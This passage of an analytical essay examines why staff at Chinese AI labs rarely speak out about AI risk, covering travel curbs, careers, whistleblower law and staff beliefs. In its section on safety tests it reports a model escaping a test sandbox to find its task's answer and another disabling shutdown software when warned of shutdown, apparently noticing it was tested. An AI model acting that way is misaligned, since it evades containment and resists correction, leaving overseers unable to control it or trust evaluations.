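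The rules became considerably stricter in 2026. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report from May based on anonymous sources, said that leading AI professionals at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before going abroad. Founders, researchers and executives had all received notice. The authorities chose them for their importance to the country, not simply their seniority or employer. Nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state-owned firms have faced such limits for years, and state-owned firms are known to hold senior executives' passports. Applying travel restrictions to private companies was unusual.

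The same article cites a Financial Times report that the authorities had barred two co-founders of Manus from leaving China. Manus, a maker of AI agents, had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion, and the authorities were investigating the sale. This is the clearest reported case of an exit ban on people in the Chinese AI industry, but it concerned a business deal, not anything the founders had said.

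General rules on exit bans followed on 15 September. According to the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, they let the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they break export control or technology transfer rules in a way that may harm China's industrial or technological security. *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), in The New Indian Express, reports that people who engage in illegal activities abroad can also be barred from leaving for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP in that article that the terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders would learn how China applies them only once there were cases.

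Two weeks later, Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, another Bloomberg report, said that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed approval, even for short trips. It was unclear whether the requirement covered the relatives of everyone on the list, but Beijing planned to add more names over time.

In October the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights and source code of models above certain performance thresholds, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). If the proposal becomes law, an employee who sent such material to a foreign journalist as evidence of danger might be breaking export rules, which could justify an exit ban under the September regulation. A letter without technical details would not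 obviously break either rule. These measures therefore make whistleblowing much riskier than they make signing a petition.

The travel limits could still discourage open criticism. A researcher who hoped to speak more freely from London would first need permission to go there, and one whose children study abroad may not want to annoy the officials who approve travel. The list also seems aimed at the few people a company could hardly replace, the group Turner thought had the most influence over Google.

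But the restrictions can't explain much of the silence. No staff of DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud signed the superintelligence statement of October 2025, which came out months before the reported approval requirement. That requirement also probably covers few people as junior as Chughtai or Coxon. At most, the restrictions strengthened an existing reluctance among senior staff.

### Whether AI risk is a forbidden subject

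The main objection to the fear explanation is that Chinese officials talk openly about losing control of AI. Xi Jinping raised the subject at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, calling for systems of risk warning and emergency response to "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control", as quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. When the Commerce Ministry defended its proposed export controls in October, its spokesperson used almost the same words. Senior computer scientists such as Andrew Yao and Gao Wen have also spoken publicly about AGI.

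Staff at the labs can evidently discuss dangerous behaviour by their own systems too. Lingua Sinica reports that a developer who trained agents for one Chinese company said the main challenge was to keep the agent from hacking websites. The developer would have been very unlikely to tell a visiting foreign writer this if AI safety were taboo. So we can reject the simplest version of the fear explanation, in which nobody at a Chinese lab dares to mention that AI might be dangerous.

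A more careful version of this view is that whether people may speak about AI risk depends on who they are and whom they criticise. Xi's remark presents the risk as something the state will manage. In her letter, our engineer would say that her employer is not managing it, and perhaps that the country should slow down. A call to slow down would conflict with the government's AI+ initiative, which aims for 70% penetration of AI in key areas of life and infrastructure by 2027. She could therefore get into trouble even if she agreed with what Xi said.

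Lingua Sinica describes an exchange that fits this version. A well-known Chinese policy expert told the visitors that safety researchers were concerned that any ordinary individual could now drive progress in frontier models. The author then asked directly whether the expert was worried about open-source AI, which Beijing officially promotes. The expert paused briefly, said no, and added that open source helps the Global South to develop. The expert may have felt unable to criticise a national policy in front of foreigners. But the expert may also have paused to think and given a sincere answer, since many people outside China believe that the benefits of open models outweigh the risks.

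The evidence that rank matters is stronger than the evidence that criticism is forbidden. Gallagher and Miller's finding that control often depends on who is posting supports the claim about rank. Chen Deli's appearance in Wuzhen and Zhang Peng's signature are consistent with it, although senior people everywhere get more invitations to speak and sign things. The experiment by King and colleagues counts against the claim that criticism is forbidden, because attacks on the government survived about as often as praise. Criticism could still be dangerous for a named employee of an important company even if it is safe for an unknown account, but the experiment did not test this.

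High rank does not fully protect people either. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and one of China's richest people, implicitly criticised the country's financial regulators in a speech. Days later the authorities halted the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group, and he largely disappeared from public view for months. Many people at today's labs were students or junior engineers then and will remember it. Ma was criticising regulators, however, whereas Zhang Peng signed a statement that named no Chinese company or official.

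Official statements about human control of AI should also give dissenters some protection. It would be awkward to punish staff for a letter that quoted Xi and asked companies to do what he said, so we might expect somebody to have tried it. Fear can explain why nobody is known to have done so only if staff are afraid of organising itself. The censorship studies give them some reason to be, because censors removed posts about collective action whether or not the posts supported the government. Censors might therefore remove such a letter even if quoting Xi protected its author.

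### The missing cases of punishment

No employee of a Chinese frontier lab is known to have been punished for raising a safety objection. The searches described in the previous section were for dissent and did not separately cover dismissals or police summonses, so they could have missed a case. But even a thorough search that found no punishments would be weak evidence against this view, because staff who are deterred do not raise objections they could be punished for.

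Assume again that the seven Chinese developers have 5,000 people working on models. Suppose that 10% of them are seriously worried and that 1% of the worried, or five people, speak out in a given year. If half of those five are punished and foreigners hear about a quarter of the cases, we would expect to hear about roughly 0.6 punishments a year, with a 54% chance of hearing about none.

If fear makes worried staff a tenth as likely to speak, the expected number of punishments we hear about falls to 0.06, and the chance of hearing about none rises to 94%. That chance is also 94% if worried staff are still 1% likely to speak but only 1% of staff are worried. The input percentages are invented, but the point does not depend on them. We can't tell from the absence of known punishments whether staff are frightened or unconcerned.

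Staff may fear punishment even if no AI researcher has been punished, because they can learn from what happened to Li, Ma and others outside their field. This makes the explanation harder to refute, but it is also a weakness. If neither punishment nor its absence would count against the explanation, its supporters need to identify some other observation that would.

Fear of punishment should lead some worried staff to speak anonymously, as 267 signatories of the American letter did, rather than silence all of them. The anonymous post that accused Huawei's Pangu team of copying a rival's model suggests that people in the Chinese industry can do this if they are angry enough. On safety, the searches found only the unverified comment under Lambert's essay. Searches could miss a sober anonymous warning, and platforms may be able to identify its author, so finding only one comment doesn't settle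 the question. Still, if many staff were worried and only fear kept them quiet, we would expect to have seen somewhat more.

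## The view that careers and missing support explain it

Even if nobody at a Chinese lab feared the state, a worried engineer there would have ordinary reasons to keep quiet. If she warned the public, she could lose money and her next job, and few organisations would help her afterwards. Rival companies have been eager to hire people like her, so she could leave instead. These pressures explain the lack of a resignation like Coxon's fairly well, but they explain the lack of an anonymous joint letter much less well, because such a letter would put few careers at risk.

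### How leaving can replace speaking up

Hirschman set out his theory of exit and voice in a 1970 book about how organisations decline and recover. Complaining takes effort and may achieve nothing, so when leaving is easy, most dissatisfied people leave. Those who care most about quality often go first, though they would have been the most effective critics, and the organisation may not learn why they left.

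Employees' objections can also be more effective when they can easily leave, because a manager has more reason to listen to someone who could soon join a rival. Loyal employees argue their case for longer before leaving, as Turner did at Google DeepMind.

Suppose an engineer at ByteDance thinks her team tests its AI agents carelessly. If Tencent has a more careful team, she can move there and avoid a public quarrel. But if she thinks AI could kill everyone, moving achieves very little, because ByteDance's models would endanger her just as much at Tencent. Hirschman similarly argued that people can stop contributing to a public good but can't escape its quality, so they have reason to keep objecting after they leave. Being able to change labs easily should therefore reduce public complaints about one lab's practices more than public warnings of catastrophe. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic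 before he denounced both.

### The job moves of 2026

The count of more than 100 senior moves comes from Ren (2026), *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙*, a report for Tech Planet. Ren acknowledges that the count is incomplete. It covers moves in senior AI jobs at both large internet firms and the "six little tigers", a group of start-ups that includes Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. ChinaTechNews's English summary described the moves more narrowly, as people leaving large internet firms.

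Ren's figure of nearly 70 specialists leaving ByteDance's Seed unit, taken from the Chinese outlet Jiemian News, also dates from 27 May 2026 or earlier. It appears in etnet's *字節跳動據報向Seed團隊提供特殊股票，以防止競爭對手挖角* (2026), published that day, so it can't include anyone who left in the second half of the year. Huxiu's *张楠退场，字节“换血”抗焦虑* (2026) reports that ByteDance lost more people from Seed and other AI teams in those months.

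A recruiter whom Ren interviewed said staff moved because large firms had fewer management posts to offer and investors were funding new companies. Ren adds that the large firms increasingly expected research to produce revenue. The recruiter thought the departures from ByteDance looked dramatic mainly because it employed so many AI staff.

He also said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had kept their people much better, and that only one core member of DeepSeek had left to found a company. If people stayed silent mainly because they could easily leave, we would expect more open disagreement at these two labs. The searches found none, although both labs are so small that this is weak evidence.

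### Lin Junyang's departure from Qwen

Lin Junyang submitted his resignation as technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen on 3 March 2026, according to TechNode's *Qwen technical lead Lin Junyang leaves Alibaba, sources say* (2026). He announced it on X the next day. Caixin's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) reports that he said he was "stepping down" and gave no further explanation. Yu Bowen, who ran the later stages of Qwen's training, resigned the same day, and a senior researcher on coding models had left in January.

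Others gave reasons for Lin's departure besides the planned split of his team. *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026) cites a source who blamed Alibaba's practice of having teams compete on the same project, which had put Lin in competition with the AI scholar Steven Hoi. There were also rumours that Lin had not left voluntarily. KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* reports that the Chinese outlet 36Kr confirmed he had submitted his resignation, but this doesn't rule out pressure from his superiors.

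None of these accounts mentions safety. Lin had an unusually good opportunity to raise it, since developers around the world were reading his posts. He was also, on Turner's theory, the sort of person a company can hardly do without. One investor told 36Kr that if Lin's group left, Qwen could fall behind by six months to a year.

His silence is still not good evidence that he was unworried or that he left in protest. Suppose that 1% of people who leave Chinese labs do so over safety, and that 90% of those people give no reason, compared with 70% of everyone else who leaves. Then 1.3% of unexplained departures would be about safety, barely more than the 1% of all departures. An unexplained departure is almost no evidence of why someone left, unless people who leave over safety are much more or much less likely than others to explain themselves.

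### Young staff and the rewards of fame

Students and recent graduates do much of the research at Chinese labs. In spring 2025 ByteDance planned to hire about 30 new PhDs for Seed, a month after it began recruiting research interns, according to Huanqiu's *字节启动2026届Top Seed校招 计划招募约30位大模型顶尖人才*. An intern needs a reference, and probably the goodwill of a supervisor who works with the lab. For a graduate from another province, a job in Beijing can also lead to local household registration, which affects where her children can go to school.

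The recruiter in Ren's report described the ideal candidate as someone from a famous university who went straight to a leading AI team, saw a project through from the start and has three to five years' experience. A young researcher who resigns in protest halfway through a project damages this record.

But youth doesn't always make people cautious. Young researchers have fewer dependants and can return to university if a job ends badly. Coxon's brief stay at Anthropic shows that people can dissent without being established at the company they criticise.

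Chinese researchers can clearly gain from being known for building models, which qualifies the claim that personal fame does little for them. Investors readily fund founders who have worked at large AI firms, and Lin started his own company after leaving. Being known for warning about models probably brings much less benefit. In the United States, a well-known critic can find work at a nonprofit, or at least an interested audience of journalists and legislators.

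### Contracts and shares

A confidentiality agreement would stop our engineer from publishing test results or internal messages, but not from saying that she thinks superintelligence is dangerous. This may not reassure her, since she would have to guess when stating an opinion would count as disclosing confidential information, and disclosing trade secrets can be a crime in China.

Non-compete agreements give employers further leverage over staff. Under China's Labour Contract Law, a company can bar senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality from joining a competitor for up to two years, if it pays them monthly compensation. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, voids such clauses for ordinary employees. Non-competes don't restrict speech, but a company can enforce them selectively. A lab could let most departing employees join rivals but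 enforce the agreement against one who had embarrassed it by speaking publicly, without citing what she said.

Alibaba brought a non-compete case against Zhou Chang, who left to lead a team at ByteDance in 2024, according to an AI-generated summary published with Caixin's report. The case evidently didn't end his career at ByteDance, because Huxiu describes him as running its multimodal work until a reorganisation in 2026. Around 30 people from ByteDance's Seed team joined Tencent, a direct rival, within a year. So companies seem to enforce non-competes selectively, and that threat is enough to worry someone who plans to criticise her employer.

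Stock options may be a stronger reason for silence. Li Liang, a vice-president at Douyin Group, said in April 2026 that Seed's technical staff receive cash and options in both ByteDance and Doubao, which vest over four years. He added that some staff might gain several hundred million yuan if business went very well, according to etnet's *抖音否認前DeepSeek研究員以年薪近億元加入字節* (2026). If the options vest in equal yearly steps, an engineer who resigns after eighteen months keeps a quarter of them.

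In May, ByteDance offered Seed staff the Doubao options at $13 a share, its first shares tied to a single business unit, according to an etnet report citing the Financial Times. A scandal about the safety of Doubao's models would barely affect ByteDance's overall value, but it could badly damage a holding tied to Seed. The engineer's colleagues hold the same options, so they would have a financial reason to resent her if she spoke out.

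Before a company lists on the stock market, its staff may own shares that they cannot easily sell, and bad publicity could delay the listing or lower the share price. After the listing, once any restrictions on selling have expired, they can sell their shares and speak more freely. If being unable to sell shares were the main obstacle to speaking out, former staff of Zhipu and MiniMax, which have already listed, should be the first to do so.

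The idea that people can't afford to dissent also applies poorly to senior staff. According to Ren's recruiter, many core researchers at Seed, DeepSeek and Moonshot earn 10 million yuan a year or more (about $1.4 million), including options, within three to five years of graduating. Someone who has earned that much for a few years can afford to be out of work for a while, though an intern probably can't.

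### Where a known critic could turn

The same recruiter estimated that only about ten companies in China can afford to train new general-purpose models year after year. A researcher who wants to keep doing this work would have a serious problem if even half of them considered her a troublemaker. Carmakers and drug companies are also hiring AI researchers, but they would have little use for a specialist in the dangers of frontier models.

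American dissenters can get help at each stage. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group behind *A Right to Warn* for free, and charities such as Whistleblower Aid offer legal support. The AI Whistleblower Initiative works specifically with people at frontier labs, and it helped assess company policies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). METR employs safety researchers who have left the labs, and several newspapers have reporters who know the subject well.

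Some of this support exists in China. Labour lawyers handle disputes over dismissal and non-competes. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, or the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance might employ a former lab researcher. It is less clear that either would want one who had publicly criticised a Chinese lab, because both probably need good relations with companies and officials. No charity in mainland China is known to specialise in helping AI whistleblowers. Founding one would be difficult, since nonprofits need official registration and a 2017 law tightly controls foreign ones.

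Chinese business reporters follow reorganisations at the labs closely, so a lack of journalists does not explain the silence. They took no more than a day to find out when Lin had resigned. A reporter with the sources to do this would have a good chance of hearing about a serious safety dispute, but might not be able to print it.

Chinese labs also seem to have fewer specialist safety jobs. In October 2026 ByteDance's Seed created a department for alignment (making models behave as people intend) and for preparing for dangers such as biological weapons. udn's *字節跳動成立AI安全部門 防AI代理失控*, which draws on the Chinese outlet The Paper, describes it as the first separate department of its kind at a frontier lab in mainland China. Most other labs had placed this work within company-wide security and compliance, although reviewers for the Future of Life Institute credited Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud with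 dedicated safety teams. Sharma, Chughtai, Engels and Benton all worked on safety. Teams like theirs bring worried people together and give them skills that other safety organisations want. If such teams are a source of dissent, more dissent may come from ByteDance in the next few years.

### Whistleblower law and company policies

In some fields China pays people to report danger. The Work Safety Law lets anyone report a serious hazard, and rules from 2018 allow rewards of up to 300,000 yuan. The law also bars employers from firing workers or cutting their pay for criticising or reporting safety problems. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for generous rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations or major hidden risks.

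None of this is likely to help our engineer. The Work Safety Law is about accidents in places such as mines and factories, and an inspector might not accept a model that deceives its testers as a hazard. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let users complain about services that break the rules. The Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report threats to network security and requires officials to keep the person's identity confidential. A report about an AI agent that hacks outside computers could qualify. But neither the 2023 rules nor the Cybersecurity Law sets out job protection for AI lab staff who warn about catastrophic risk or covers warnings to the press.

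California's SB 53 is much closer to what Coxon would need. It protects certain employees of frontier developers who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. Illinois has similar provisions. These protections also apply to reports to the authorities, so they would not obviously have covered her post.

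Company policies differ even more. The Future of Life Institute scored whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the overall averages and some of the component scores.

| Score out of 10 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
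| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exceptions to non-disclosure agreements | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for going to the media as a last resort | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Institute gave no points where it had no information, which may explain the zeros. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer its survey, and Zhipu answered but skipped the questions on whistleblowing, so any of them might have an internal policy that outsiders can't see. Google's score, by contrast, is based largely on what it told the Institute in the survey. The index didn't cover ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot or MiniMax. Some companies outside China also scored low, with xAI receiving 1.0 and the French company Mistral 0.5.

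Alibaba's few points come from a code of ethics that tells staff to report violations to a compliance officer and promises no retaliation. The Institute's reviewers doubted that promise, citing retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault. They found similar gaps between policy and practice at American companies, the largest at Meta, which had enforced an agreement not to disparage the company. Yet 62 people at Meta signed the July letter, so staff can speak out without a good policy. A secret policy could still protect staff who know about it, but outsiders could do little to help them enforce it.

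### Why some American staff speak anyway

American lab staff also have confidentiality agreements and large amounts of unvested equity, so it is unclear why these would silence only Chinese staff. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped organise *A Right to Warn*, still refused.

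However, there were only six publicised resignations in 2026, so contracts and shares seem to deter nearly everyone in the United States as well. If weaker support and a smaller job market made Chinese staff half as likely as Americans to resign publicly, the expected number of such resignations at the seven Chinese developers would fall from 1.1 a year to about 0.6, with a 57% chance of seeing none. A modest difference in support and job prospects would therefore be enough to make their absence unsurprising.

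The same argument doesn't work for joint letters. If people signed at the same rate as for the American letter of July 2026, a letter would attract about 200 signatures from the 5,000 people assumed to work on models in China. Even if career risks reduced this by nine-tenths, 20 people would sign. An option to sign anonymously should make the reduction smaller, because signers' shares would keep vesting as long as nobody identified them.

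Missing support explains the lack of public dissent better than the risks to individual careers do. Two nonprofits helped organise the July letter, and a worried engineer in Beijing has no obvious equivalent to call. Staff who would gladly sign a letter may never receive one. But this explanation depends partly on politics, because the state decides which nonprofits may operate and what they can safely organise. It also explains the absence of a letter with a thousand signatures better than the absence of one like *A Right to Warn*, which needed only thirteen.

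## The view that staff do not expect catastrophe

Most staff at Chinese labs may not be alarmed about AI. They may expect it to take over their jobs, or to misbehave in ways that engineers can fix, but not to kill people or escape human control. The evidence for this is unusually direct, because visitors asked lab staff about the future of AI and published the answers. But a worried engineer who was being discreet might have given the same answers.

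### What visitors heard in 2026

The nine-day tour that Lambert joined began at the end of April 2026 and stopped in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Kevin Xu, who writes Interconnected, estimated that the group spoke to researchers from about 85% of China's leading labs. He himself spent time with people from Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and ByteDance's Seed, which covers all seven developers compared here except Tencent.

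Lambert asked researchers at Chinese labs about the economics of AI, its long-term social risks and how models ought to behave. He reported in Interconnects that far fewer of them had sophisticated opinions on these questions, or wanted to influence the outcome, than researchers in the United States. Even those who spoke English well responded to the more philosophical questions with "a simple confusion", as if he had made a category error. They thought their role was to build the best model.

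Kevin Xu heard researchers at different labs define AGI the same way, as the point when "the AI can replace me". They did not sound worried. They were curious whether people could build a machine more capable than its makers, and would happily move on to something else if that happened. When asked about safety, they agreed that AI should not do bad things but thought the government could handle that.

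Alex Colville, who wrote Lingua Sinica's account, heard the bluntest remarks at Moonshot, one of the most research-oriented companies on the tour. Technicians there called AI safety research "overrated" and saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence in their own models because the company had so little computing power. One said he was more concerned about jobs than about existential risks.

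These three accounts describe the same tour, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they came from three separate visits. Colville notes that the group generally met only a few people at each company and could not tell whether they were representative. The hosts were also eager to impress. Kevin Xu merged private conversations into composite observations without naming labs, so a reader can't tell whether an attitude was common across labs or came from two or three talkative teams.

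Language may also have contributed to the confusion. Someone with good technical English may still struggle to discuss the fate of humanity in it. Asking in Chinese would not have removed the problem, because the usual word for AI safety, *anquan*, also means security. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes that in China the word has more often referred to public safety and social stability. An engineer asked about *anquan* might reasonably answer by discussing content filters.

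Triolo's remark comes from Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of reports on the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July. There, Alvin Wang Graylin concludes that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as compliance rather than a research priority of their own, and are largely unconcerned about loss of control. Triolo was more impressed, and described a major change in Chinese thinking on safety since 2025. But most of his examples were state-backed laboratories and university institutes, so both men may be right.

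The tour also took place before the events that alarmed many Americans, including OpenAI's hacking incident in July. Opinion at the labs does not seem to have changed completely since then. According to *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a September Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, some engineers at China's top labs still regarded the apocalypse as something like a first-world problem. Some said the technology was at such an early stage that an existential threat seemed distant.

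### Expecting AGI without catastrophe

Coxon's warning depends on four claims: that AI will match people at AI research, that research will then accelerate until systems far exceed human ability, that nobody will know how to control those systems, and that they will be able to do enormous harm. A researcher who says "AGI is when the AI can replace me" is committed only to the first claim and can still doubt any of the others.

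jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, gives his impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". In other words, they are convinced that AGI is coming but have not adopted the idea of artificial superintelligence. This fits what Graylin and colleagues report from Shanghai, where people at the labs defined AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and saw it as one long-term goal among several. Someone with this picture of the future would worry about employment first, as Chen Deli did in Wuzhen.

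In *Mandate of AI* (2026), Afra Wang, the only member of the tour who had grown up in China, contrasts Silicon Valley's idea of software that rapidly improves itself with a Chinese idea of intelligence that has to interact with the physical world. She draws on the work of Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab. A machine that has to learn in factories and on roads would probably improve more slowly, which would give people more time to notice if something was wrong. An engineer who expects slower progress, rightly or wrongly, has less reason for alarm.

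The difference may be shrinking. jacquesthibs reported in November that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Neither remark shows that the speaker was afraid, since a lab short of staff and chips could see automated research mainly as a way to save both.

The American labs may be the unusual ones. The founders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all talked about the dangers of superintelligence from early on, and their companies attracted recruits who had been reading about the subject for years. DeepSeek's roots in finance and Qwen's in e-commerce gave such people less reason to apply. Even in the United States, the July letter was far more popular at Anthropic than at Meta, probably partly because the two companies hire different kinds of people.

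Chinese engineers also hear reasons to distrust American warnings. *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques*, by Hall, Pan and Baptista, reports that after Amodei called for a slower pace in September, researchers and state media in China argued that slowing down would protect the American lead. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes a China Daily editorial that described the calls by Amodei, Altman and Musk as a "coordinated play". An engineer who accepts this will give little weight to the worries of Anthropic's chief executive. She should find it harder to dismiss Coxon, who gave up equity to criticise his own employer, but she may have heard his argument presented only as part of the same effort to protect the American lead.

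### The capability gap

In September 2026 Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, offered a different explanation for the lack of alarm, telling reporters that leading American companies might be able to perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers could not. He said those companies had massive computing power and perhaps only they knew how advanced their models were (*Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, a Reuters report in The Standard). He thought Chinese developers might need to "speed up their pace" until they could feel these risks too, but also said the country needed to balance development against risk.

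Huawei is the main domestic supplier of the equipment that Chinese labs would need to go faster, so Eric Xu had a commercial reason to recommend that they speed up. Qian had no such reason, and she told the Wall Street Journal something similar about the gap, as Stan (2026) notes in *‘Speed up their pace’*. She thought people at American labs might see more dangerous things because their systems were more advanced. According to Mint, she also said that Chinese researchers lacked the American culture of evaluating AI's effect on society, which a faster pace would not fix.

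Most estimates put the gap between Chinese and American models at less than a year. In May 2026 Lambert put Chinese models three to nine months behind the American frontier. Wang cited a rough estimate of seven months by the research organisation Epoch, and thought the actual gap might be widening.

Much of the recent American alarm is about hacking ability, where the gap between Chinese and American models appears considerable. In July, the British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated attack with 32 steps. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. These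 results are preliminary and cover few tasks, but they support Eric Xu's claim that American staff work with more dangerous systems.

A seven-month gap can only delay alarm. If staff become alarmed once their own models reach a certain level, a Chinese counterpart to the letter of 28 July 2026 would be expected around the end of February 2027. With Lambert's range, it could come between late October 2026 and late April 2027, so its absence in early December is unsurprising.

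The same reasoning doesn't explain older cases well. *A Right to Warn* appeared in June 2024, when OpenAI's best public model was GPT-4o. Chinese labs had reached roughly that level by early 2025, and the searches found no similar letter from their staff in the nearly two years since. So capability can't be the only cause of dissent. Coxon warned about superintelligence, which no lab has built.

The most dangerous systems are in San Francisco, but that also gives an engineer in Hangzhou no reason to feel safer, because one that escaped human control would threaten her too. She can read much of what their developers publish. Wang found people online studying the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's 245-page report on a model they could not use, and every researcher Wang met was an enthusiastic user of Claude.

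The gap matters more in deciding whom to blame. If American companies will determine when superintelligence arrives, persuading Moonshot to slow down would achieve little. A worried engineer there might sincerely think her employer was not the problem. That would explain why staff have not protested against Chinese labs, but not why they have not called for the whole industry to stop.

### Chinese models in safety tests

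Chinese developers have already seen some of the behaviour that worries Americans. In August 2026 the security firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had escaped a cybersecurity test environment onto the open internet, where it found the answer to its task instead of working it out. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) notes that it hacked no one. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report, describes the environment as a British AI Security Institute testing sandbox. The incident was public before Eric Xu made his remarks.

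In October Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of a new DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model did better than earlier V4 models in several evaluations. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. It did so in 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun took no money or special access from DeepSeek, and cautioned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested.

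These incidents weaken the claim that Chinese staff can't yet see the risks, but they don't show how staff interpret what they see. An engineer might look at the drop from 39% to 2% and conclude that a better instruction largely fixes the problem. A more pessimistic colleague could accept the same figures but worry that a more capable model might ignore the instruction, or follow it only when the situation looks like a test.

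Staff at DeepSeek know that agents misbehave. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites a DeepSeek paper, co-authored by Liang Wenfeng, which warns that agent behaviour can be "untrustworthy". She argues that Chinese firms are investing so heavily in agents that more worrying behaviour will probably emerge eventually, and that accelerating would be the wrong response in either country. If she is right, staff at Chinese labs will have something specific to object to before superintelligence arrives.

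### What surveys add

The best-known surveys are only indirect evidence of what staff expect, because they did not sample staff of frontier labs. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. About 83% of respondents in China agreed, against 39% in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, so its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the population as a whole, and therefore somewhat closer to lab staff. But the question was about ordinary products, and people who like those may still fear superintelligence.

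In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of researchers on extreme risk, with answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 5%. The sample was worldwide, so we can't tell from this figure whether researchers in China were less worried than the rest.

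In an earlier survey, from 2016, Grace's group did compare countries on a related question. They asked 352 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median forecast was 28 years among those who had been undergraduates in China and 76 years among those who had been undergraduates in the United States. The answers are a decade old, and some of the Chinese graduates no doubt worked abroad, but the results don't support the idea that Chinese researchers find very powerful AI harder to imagine. If staff of Chinese labs are less worried, this is more likely because of what they think such AI would do.

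### How rare worry would have to be

Widespread disbelief could explain the lack of resignations even if some staff are worried. Suppose that a fifth of the 26,259 people at the three American labs, about 5,250, are seriously worried. The six publicised resignations in 2026 would then be roughly one for every 875 worried people. If only 2% of the 5,000 people assumed to work on models in China are worried, that is 100 people. At the American rate, there would be 0.11 resignations a year among them and an 89% chance of none, even if Chinese staff were as free to speak as their American counterparts.

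The result is less clear for letters. About 4% of staff at the three American labs signed one in July, or one in five of those who were worried, on the same assumption. If 100 Chinese staff were worried and the same share signed, a letter would have 20 signatures, more than *A Right to Warn* had.

But worried people also have to find each other. If a fifth of a lab's staff are worried and each person has ten close colleagues, a worried engineer has an 89% chance of having at least one close colleague who is also worried. If only 2% are worried, the chance is 18%. If Chinese labs are closer to the second figure, most of their worried staff would have no close colleague who agreed with them, and would be unlikely to start a letter. Safety teams would make it easier to find allies, but few Chinese labs have had one. Widespread disbelief could therefore also explain the missing letters by isolating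 the few who worry.

### Whether staff disbelieve or do not say

The economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for misrepresenting one's views in public because of what others might do or think. The pressure can come from colleagues as well as from the state. A junior researcher at Moonshot whose colleagues call safety research overrated may keep her fears to herself so that they take her seriously. Some staff in San Francisco may instead exaggerate their fears because their friends are afraid.

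Kuran's theory shows how silence can hide widespread worry. Ten engineers at one lab might all be privately alarmed but differ in how many others must speak before they will. The first will speak alone, the second needs one person to have spoken, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Once the first speaks, each prompts the next until all ten have spoken. But if the first engineer takes out a mortgage and decides to wait until one other person has spoken, nobody speaks. All ten are as alarmed as before, but an outsider would see no dissent.

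What the visitors' reports can tell us therefore depends on how candid people were. Imagine that a visitor asks 40 staff about catastrophic risk and none admits to being worried:

| Share of staff who are worried | Chance that none of the 40 admits it, if half of worried staff would | Chance that none admits it, if one in twenty would |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 55% |
| 3% | 55% | 94% |

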